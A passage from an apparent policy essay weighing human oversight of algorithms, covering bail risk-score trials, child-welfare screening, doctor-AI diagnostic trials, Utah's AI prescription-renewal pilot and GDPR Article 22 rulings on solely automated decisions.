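No defendant's case in the trial was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate a range for how the score would have done by itself. The outcome is known where the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and unknown only where the judge set bail and the score recommended release. That happened in 9% of cases where the judge did not see the score and 7% where the judge did. These cases were few enough for the range to be informative, and throughout it the score alone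 would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts about each defendant.

The comparison doesn't show that Dane County's judges were better than the score at telling risky defendants from safe ones, because the score was also harsher. It recommended bail in 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. About a quarter of defendants were rearrested. If roughly that share would have been rearrested after release without payment, a rule that sets bail for 36 people in every 100 must do so unnecessarily for at least 11, however well it ranks them. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate constant, but the Dane County trial did not. However, a harsher rule should also catch more of the people who go on to offend, and the trial found no significant difference there.

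Whether the PSA is harsher than the judges depends on the place. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah, run by much of the same team, in which the judges were far harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation made the same choice about 20% of the time, and judges who had seen it did so 28% of the time. The PSA's scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own rule for turning them into recommendations.

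| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Who saw the score | All judges | Judges in a random half of cases | Judges in a random half of cases |
| Score recommends the harsher option | 16% | 36% | 35% |
| Judges choose the harsher option | 17% | 25% | 79% |

The harsher option is detention in the mid-Atlantic city and anything stricter than release without payment in the other two places. The differences in the bottom two rows explain much of why the studies seem to conflict. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges were about as strict as the algorithm, so their overrides mostly changed who went to jail rather than how many, and usually made that choice worse. In Dane County, overrides mostly spared people bail.

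Whether judges are preferable to the score in Dane County also depends on how much unnecessary bail matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges were clearly better only if one unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a rearrest. In the longer version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The threshold for violent crime is low because only 5% of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so nearly all bail set to prevent it is unnecessary. The score alone was not clearly better for any of the three outcomes at any ratio the team tested, from 0.01 to 100. These are interim results, based on about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

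### Child-welfare staff who had the right records

Bail judges mostly second-guess a score that is working as designed, but staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were given wrong scores for a time because of a fault. The county's Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Staff see the score when they decide which calls about a child to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how they responded to the wrong scores.

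Staff resisted many, though not all, of the wrong scores because they could see other information about the family. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the fault had miscalculated inputs about a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services, but staff could look up the correct history in the county's data systems and had enough freedom to act on it. A worker who read a long record of past referrals and then saw a low score had a specific reason to distrust the score.

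The Allegheny staff had a much easier task than a bail judge does. To improve on a working algorithm, the judge must have relevant information that the algorithm lacks, and weigh it correctly. The Allegheny staff only had to notice that a score did not fit the facts it was supposed to summarise. Access to the correct records can raise *c* in the override formula (the share of errors corrected) without making staff any more likely to reject a score that is right.

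The study is good evidence that staff at an agency with real caseloads do not simply accept every score they are shown. It is not proof that they made better decisions about children overall. The fault was an accident in one county, and rejecting a miscalculated score does not guarantee the right decision about a family. Selective labels are a problem here too, because the county learns less about families it does not investigate.

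### Professionals who oversee a discriminatory AI

Lawmakers also expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave some of them recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others from a generic AI system that discriminated.

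The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent it from discriminating. Replacing it with the fair system reduced gender bias, which human oversight had not done, but did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

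The contrast with Allegheny makes sense because a miscalculated family history conflicts with a record that a worker can open, while discrimination usually conflicts with nothing in the applicant's file. Discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, so a reviewer who sees one rejected candidate at a time may reasonably take each for a close call. Someone who compares rejection rates across hundreds of decisions is much better placed to notice it. The reviewers may also share the system's biases, in which case its recommendations will look right to them. The safeguard failed a direct test in this experiment, but the decisions were constructed, so the result can't show how often a bank's own staff would catch a biased recommendation.

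### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that governments have made human review a condition for using algorithms without checking that the review works. Green examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents, and sorted them into three types.

Twenty of these policies, including the GDPR in its Article 22, restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Green objects that most high-stakes public algorithms already have a person making the final decision, so these rules do not cover them. Where the rules do apply, an agency can avoid them by adding someone to rubber-stamp the output. Many of the rules also give people a right to request human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right and have the means to use it, and only after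 the harm has begun.

Another 14 policies stress that officials keep their discretion. Green argues that people tend to use discretion badly, following wrong advice and rejecting good advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

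The last seven policies require human involvement to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but Green finds that they share three elements: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Judges and welfare officials already have the power to disagree, and Green thinks the evidence shows that this power has not improved their decisions. The other two elements are either very hard to achieve or unlikely to help.

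Green's second charge is that ineffective review does harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The foundation behind the PSA emphasises that judges are not required to follow it. If the score leads to a bad decision, the vendor and the agency can blame the judge or caseworker who had the final say.

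Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but would replace trust in the individual reviewer with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned human review works. If there is too little evidence that review is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, the agency may not use it. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and cannot start using the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

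The bail studies support much of this. In the mid-Atlantic city, a rule guaranteeing judges' discretion would have protected a practice that made predictions worse. But overrides in Dane County mostly spared people bail, and there is no good evidence that they made decisions less accurate, so Green's claim that officials typically override algorithms in harmful ways is too general.

### The reply from Allegheny

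Green mentions the Allegheny study in half a sentence, then cites other evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgments worse. The study deserves more weight because it supports the best argument for keeping a reviewer even where review usually lowers accuracy. The Allegheny system miscalculated its inputs. Testing the tool before adoption, with correctly calculated inputs, would have shown how staff handle ordinary errors but not how they handle a breakdown. If the county had acted on the scores without review, every wrong score would have taken effect until somebody found the fault.

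The strength of this argument depends on how often systems break down. Suppose a reviewer lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the system works and raises it by 30 when it is faulty. Review then improves average accuracy only if the system is faulty more than about 6% of the time. A well-maintained system should be faulty less often than that. The case for review is stronger if breakdowns cause worse errors than reviewers do, or if breakdowns last a long time because nobody else is checking.

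Green's proposal could account for this if agencies tested review under both conditions. During a trial, an agency could show staff some deliberately miscalculated scores, keep these from affecting any real family or defendant, and record how many of the miscalculated scores and how many of the correct ones staff rejected. That would measure *c* and *w* directly. The Allegheny evidence suggests giving staff in such a trial the source records and the authority to act on them. If the concern is discrimination, the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that the agency should also monitor decisions in bulk.

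It is harder to decide how much evidence Green should demand. Angelova and colleagues needed dozens of judges and tens of thousands of near-randomly assigned cases, and still could not reliably identify the good judges. Dane County's trial was simpler to run, but with 1,891 cases it left several comparisons unsettled. A small agency could not produce evidence of that quality and would have to rely on results from elsewhere. Those results may not apply locally, since the same score was stricter than the judges in Wisconsin and far more lenient than the judges in Utah.

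## Doctors working with AI that outperforms them

Medical researchers can use old cases with a known diagnosis to score doctors, an AI system and the two together on the same scale. This avoids a problem in bail research, where researchers cannot see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In the best-known of these medical trials, the AI alone did much better than the doctors who could consult it. Some physicians now argue that requiring a doctor's approval will soon make care worse.

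### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked all of this without knowing which group each answer came from, so the score covers more than the final diagnosis.

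Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The physicians in the trial could ask GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked in a chat window. None had to approve or reject a finished answer from it, so the 16-point gap between 92% and 76% does not measure the effect of requiring a human sign-off. Nine of the 25 physicians had used such a tool at most once before. The researchers, by contrast, gave GPT-4 the whole case with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped the physicians. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they did not test this or any other explanation.

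Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how the doctors and the AI worked together. Their trial, run in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 physicians, used the same six cases and scoring. The AI was again GPT-4, this time with detailed standing instructions. One group pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first, pasted in the case and their answers, and then had to keep or revise those answers. The system could then show both groups a table of where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

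| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% (median 89.5%) |

The doctors in the second trial clearly gained from the AI, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone was not statistically significant. The size of that gap is uncertain, since the AI's mean score was 87% and its median was 89.5% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), and both come from only 30 answers. The trial could easily have missed a shortfall of several points.

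Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. Their explanation is plausible, but no one randomised doctors between the old interface and the new one, and the doctors in the second trial had more experience with AI. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, so part of their gain may come from looking at the case twice.

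Even so, the second trial resembles a sign-off more than the first does, because the doctors saw a complete answer from the AI before finalizing their own. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's view and fell in 12. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher still on those items. Much of the loss in the first trial therefore looks avoidable.

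The kind of task may also matter. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

### Doctors who saw planted errors

The AI in both diagnostic trials was usually right. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments in which researchers made the AI wrong on purpose. In one, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues worked with 44 physicians in Lahore who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half could consult accurate AI suggestions on six cases. For the other half, three of the six suggestions contained errors. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

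In one of those cases, the patient's symptoms and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, citing an electrical muscle test that was not in the file. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had noticed many wrong scores because the records contradicted them. The Lahore physicians could have caught this error in a similar way, and they had taken a course that should have helped them do so, but their group still scored much lower overall. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

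The other experiment included that comparison. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to prevent this. Requiring a doctor's sign-off would have been weak protection against either of these faulty systems.

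### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Doctors can also do worse with AI advice that is merely uncertain. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the likelihood of several conditions. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' readings, but seeing the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

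The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence correctly, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, an error called AI neglect. They also treated the prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same image they were reading.

As an example of the second error, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI then flags the patient, and its flags are also three times as common in people with the disease. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies by three again and gets odds of 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the AI was responding only to the same shadow, the probability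 is still 25%.

AI neglect by itself should not make anyone worse off, because giving a useful opinion too little weight still captures some of its value, but double counting can do harm. When the AI was confident, its prediction usually moved radiologists in the right direction, and their readings improved. When it was uncertain, its prediction added little to what they could already see, and those who moved towards it often abandoned a better judgement of their own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help, which is close to confidence-based routing.

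### Combining judgements before anyone revises them

People and AI can still be more accurate together if a hospital collects their judgements separately. In *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (PNAS, 2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues had five language models diagnose 2,133 written cases that physicians on an online platform had already diagnosed, then used a statistical rule to merge the ranked lists. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of physicians alone or models alone, because physicians and models made different mistakes and one often had the right diagnosis when the other missed it.

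This result shows that doctors have knowledge that the models lack, but it doesn't test human oversight, because no doctor in the study reviewed a model's answer. A formula combined the answers, so no doctor could be swayed by a fluent wrong answer or overrule a correct one. The benefit of combining answers depends on how independent the errors are. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

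The trial by Everett and colleagues shows that a doctor's diagnoses can influence the AI's, even when the AI is instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when the doctor had already pasted in an answer. A doctor in the second group who took the AI's agreement as confirmation was therefore often seeing their own answer repeated.

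A hospital that wants the benefit of two opinions should therefore record the doctor's diagnosis and the AI's before either has access to the other's, and send cases where they disagree to another doctor or for further tests. The drawback is that a doctor who works through every case from the start saves no time. Much of the commercial appeal of AI is that the doctor can glance at a finished answer and approve it.

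### The argument that the doctor will make care worse

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors working with or without it (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*). Their claim covers "cognitive" work: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at all five, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills through relying on it. They think doctors who can correct the better AI's errors will then introduce more errors than they remove.

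The evidence for AI's diagnostic ability is strong, though some comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the main studies. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. A Microsoft system made about four times as many correct diagnoses as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do.

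The evidence that doctors *lower* the AI's accuracy is more mixed. The essay cites the 2024 meta-analysis, in which teams did worse than the AI when the AI was the stronger partner. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, but that review found only that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also compares the 92% and 76% from the trial by Goh and colleagues. That comparison is poor evidence about sign-off for the reasons above, and the later trial with the same cases found a much smaller gap.

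But the argument should grow stronger as AI improves. The override formula implies that a better AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to wrongly override. A workflow that roughly preserves GPT-4's accuracy could still reduce the accuracy of a much better model.

Medical Economics also reports that two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

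### Patients are harder than written cases

Robert Wachter, the physician whose book the JAMA essay set out to rebut, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But a written case comes from a doctor who knew which details to record. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed far less well when laypeople described the case to it than when given the written version.

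In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing a scenario they had read, not an illness of their own. One of them reduced "the worst headache of their life" to a bad headache, which someone with that headache would be unlikely to do. The pair prefer the evidence on AMIE, a Google system that took histories from patients itself. Expert physicians gave AMIE favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. But AMIE's patients were actors, so this evidence has some of the weakness for which Emanuel and Baker-Butler reject the Oxford study.

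Their best evidence comes from 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patient and drafted recommendations that the doctor could see. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors' final ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The study therefore supports letting an AI handle simple cases in which it is confident, but provides little evidence about the patients it would pass to a doctor.

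Other replies do not depend on accuracy. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports a related argument from Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the physicians behind the 2024 trial. They argue that someone must weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result, and that AI cannot do this however accurate it becomes. This is a good reason to have a doctor who is answerable for a patient's care and discusses the options with the patient, but a weaker reason to have that doctor approve every routine output, since a person can be responsible for a service without checking each result.

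The loss of skill complicates both positions. Researchers have documented it among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. The JAMA essay treats it as one more reason to expect doctors to fall behind. But someone has to treat the patients whom the AI cannot, and to take over when it breaks down. A doctor who mostly clicks "approve" will get worse at that work and at spotting the AI's errors. If hospitals keep doctors as a safeguard, those doctors need to continue diagnosing some patients without AI.

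### Utah's pilot of renewals without a doctor's signature

In January 2026, Utah allowed an AI service called Doctronic to renew prescriptions under the state's "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets officials waive rules so that companies can try out new technology. For $4, Doctronic can renew any of about 190 medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The approval eventually allows renewals without human sign-off on each one, but the company has to reach that point in stages.

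Doctors must review the first 250 requests in each class of medicine before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after it has been sent. They then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment plan or renewing controlled substances. Doctronic must verify each patient's identity and prescription, and report to the state.

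There is no good public evidence that renewals without prior review have begun. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order. According to Deseret News (2026), the pilot must complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, or at least 2,250 in total, before it can leave the first phase. But state data in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If only those completed requests count toward the threshold, the pilot was far from meeting it.

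Doctronic says its AI agreed with doctors 97% of the time and no patient came to harm. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in those cases both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. Utah has set a stricter public standard for a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of AI Policy requires agreement above 98% in Legion's first 250 cases and above 99% in the next 1,000. The system must also pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or whenever the patient asks. Doctronic's 97% would fall below Legion's first threshold if both companies measure agreement the same way.

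A high agreement rate is reassuring only if the doctors judge each request before they see what the AI decided. Otherwise automation bias will inflate the rate. The samples are also too small to reveal rare harms reliably. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000 has about a 22% chance of appearing among 250 cases and a 71% chance among 1,250.

The sharpest medical criticism is that the AI may lack information it needs about the patient. Some of the medicines on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes. The system cannot reliably refer worrying cases to a doctor if it never receives the information that makes them worrying. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which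 officials had not consulted before the launch, called for the programme's immediate suspension and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not yet decided whether a company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Utah has been more cautious with first prescriptions. In October it authorised an AI system to issue them for acne, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a doctor must still review every case.

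## GDPR Article 22: decisions made solely by machine

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR when a machine alone makes an important decision about someone. So would a European company that renewed prescriptions with no doctor involved, as Doctronic hopes to do in Utah.

The rule is much older than current AI. A French law of 1978 restricted automated judgments of people's behaviour, and the EU adopted a similar rule in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. In explaining a 1992 draft of that directive, the European Commission warned that human decision-makers may give a machine's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. The Commission used this concern, which researchers now call automation bias, to support a rule that relies on human decision-makers.

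### What the article forbids and allows

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing of personal data and either has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A film recommendation has no such effect, so the article does not apply to it.

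People have a right not to be subject to these decisions, and the EU Court of Justice treats that right as a ban that holds even if nobody objects. An organisation may let a machine decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

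An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Suppose an online lender's software refuses a loan. No human took part and the effect is significant, so the lender needs one of Article 22's exceptions. It will probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract. If that argument succeeds, the applicant can still dispute the refusal, explain that a debt on the file belongs to someone else, and ask for a person to review the case.

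An applicant who doesn't know why the software refused them can hardly dispute the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a customer could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that people can demand an explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

All of these rights, including the right to contest a decision, apply only if the decision was *solely* automated, with no meaningful human involvement. A bank whose staff genuinely review every application therefore owes applicants no review under Article 22, even if the staff make more mistakes than the software. Other laws may still provide an appeal.

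### When human involvement counts

The GDPR does not define meaningful involvement. The EU's data protection authorities set out a test in *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), which their joint body, now the European Data Protection Board, still uses. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token involvement, such as having an employee routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result.

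The Court of Justice extended the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score, but it gave only a general account, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because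 it did not know how the score worked.

Two disputes in Amsterdam show how a court can apply the test to actual reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company said that a risk team in Kraków investigated these cases and that two team members had to agree before it removed a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2023. It found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber could not show that they had any real influence on the outcome.

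The other dispute concerned Ola, a rival ride-hailing company that docked drivers' pay for trips its system classified as invalid. The District Court found no human involvement in these deductions and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them.

### Why good review can look like rubber-stamping

The evidence on human-AI teams shows why courts and regulators can be misled if they judge whether human review is real by how often reviewers disagree with the machine.

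Suppose an AI decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 950 right. One reviewer overrides it 15 times, fixing 10 errors but introducing 5 new ones, which raises accuracy from 95% to 95.5%. Another overrides it 120 times, fixing 25 errors but introducing 95 new ones, which lowers accuracy to 88%. An inspector who judged the reviewers by their number of overrides would suspect the first of rubber-stamping and praise the second.

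Even a skilled reviewer will lower accuracy by overriding too often. The AI made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, so at most 50 overrides can correct an error, and every further override reverses a correct decision. If a reviewer overrides more than 100 decisions, accuracy must fall. In general, review lowers accuracy whenever the override rate is more than twice the AI's error rate.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its decisions. In a sample of 200 cases, this reviewer has about a 13% chance of overriding nothing, and so looking the same as someone who clicks "approve" without reading.

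The SCHUFA ruling makes the problem more pressing, because part of the evidence against the company was how consistently lenders followed its scores. Lenders might do so because they are lazy or because the scores are good. Under the ruling, the scoring needs one of the three exceptions and applicants must have the safeguards that go with it, but lenders don't have to disagree with the score more often. That seems sensible for a very accurate system, because a bank can admit that the machine in effect decides and give applicants a way to challenge the decision, instead of paying staff to make the process look independent.

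### Authority and attention instead of override rates

Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement depends on the reviewer's authority and competence and the data they considered, not on how often they override the AI. A loan officer who reads each file and could refuse to follow the AI passes that test even if they agree with it 99% of the time.

This reply is right about the law, and some failures of attention are easy to detect without counting overrides. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the American insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that an automated system had marked for denial. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds, however good the system is. A European regulator could ask for similar records and check whether reviewers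 can open the underlying file, whether they record a view before seeing the AI's, and whether managers penalise them for disagreeing with it.

Giving reviewers authority and having them pay attention does not guarantee better decisions. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority to overrule the algorithm and had information it lacked, but an estimated 90% of them still did worse than it did. The European recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject the AI's advice, but they followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. An organisation could therefore satisfy the regulators' test with human review that makes its decisions less accurate.

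Attention is also hard to sustain when errors are rare, so a reviewer who passes an inspection in the first month may be skimming by the sixth. The best check is the test with planted errors already suggested for child-welfare scores, which distinguishes a loan officer who agrees because the AI is right from one who agrees with everything. Article 22 does not require such a test. However, under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should use their data protection impact assessments (the risk analyses that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing) to record the degree of human involvement in decisions, and test results would be far more informative there than a job description.

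### Reviewing every case or only contested ones

Article 22 in effect gives organisations two ways to use a human. They can have a person take a meaningful part in every decision, so that the article does not apply, or they can automate under an exception and provide a person when someone asks. On accuracy alone, review on request has a clear advantage. People who think the machine is wrong are probably right more often than chance, so the AI's error rate should be higher in contested cases. That makes it easier for a reviewer to fix more decisions than they spoil.

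To see how large the effect could be, suppose an AI decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 95% right. It refuses 2,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly, and wrongly grants another 100. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly reverses 5% of the right ones. Forty percent of the people wrongly refused contest the decision, compared with 10% of those rightly refused.

| Who reviews what | Cases reviewed | Errors fixed | Errors made | Final accuracy | People wrongly refused at the end |
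|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 400 |
| Every decision | 10,000 | 200 | 475 | 92.3% | 635 |
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 160 | 80 | 95.8% | 240 |
| Contested refusals only | 320 | 64 | 8 | 95.6% | 336 |

Reviewing every decision is the worst option here, even for claimants. The reviewer grants the benefit to 160 people whom the AI wrongly refused, but refuses it to 395 others who should have received it. The AI is right about only half of the contested refusals, so the same reviewer does much more good than harm when reviewing those.

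These rates are invented, and real ones could differ in either direction. A claimant who contests can supply facts the AI never had, which should help the reviewer correct more errors. The better bail judges did well because they used information the algorithm didn't have. A reviewer with 320 cases can also spend far longer on each than one with 10,000. But an employee asked to reconsider the organisation's own refusal may be inclined to defend it. And if rightly and wrongly refused people contest equally often, the AI is right in 80% of contested cases, the same as among all refusals.

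The main weakness of review on request is that it misses people who never ask for it. In the example, 240 of the 400 wrongly refused claimants don't contest the decision, so the reviewer never sees their cases. American health insurance provides real figures, although they cover both human and automated decisions. According to KFF, a health policy research group, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and insurers reversed about 82% of those they reconsidered.

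Some of these reversals probably resulted from new paperwork rather than a mistake in the original decision. Still, the high reversal rate suggests that appeals pick out bad decisions well, though this may help little because there were so few appeals. If more than about 11% of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, most wrongful denials stood.

People who do not contest a decision are unlikely to be a random group. Contesting takes time, literacy and some confidence that an official will listen, and the people who depend most on a benefit may have the least of these. An error that mainly affects recent immigrants, for example, could therefore produce few complaints. Review on request also misses benefits granted by mistake, since the recipients have little reason to contest them.

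Where a wrongful refusal does serious harm, the table suggests that reviewing every refusal is better than waiting for complaints. It protects people whether or not they know their rights, and leaves the mostly correct grants alone. It requires about six times as many reviews, and in the example it is worthwhile only because the AI is much less accurate on refusals than on grants. An organisation that cannot review every refusal could review a random sample of the uncontested ones. If it found many errors, it would know that a lack of complaints did not mean the decisions were sound, and could reopen similar cases.

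### What dignity and contestability can justify

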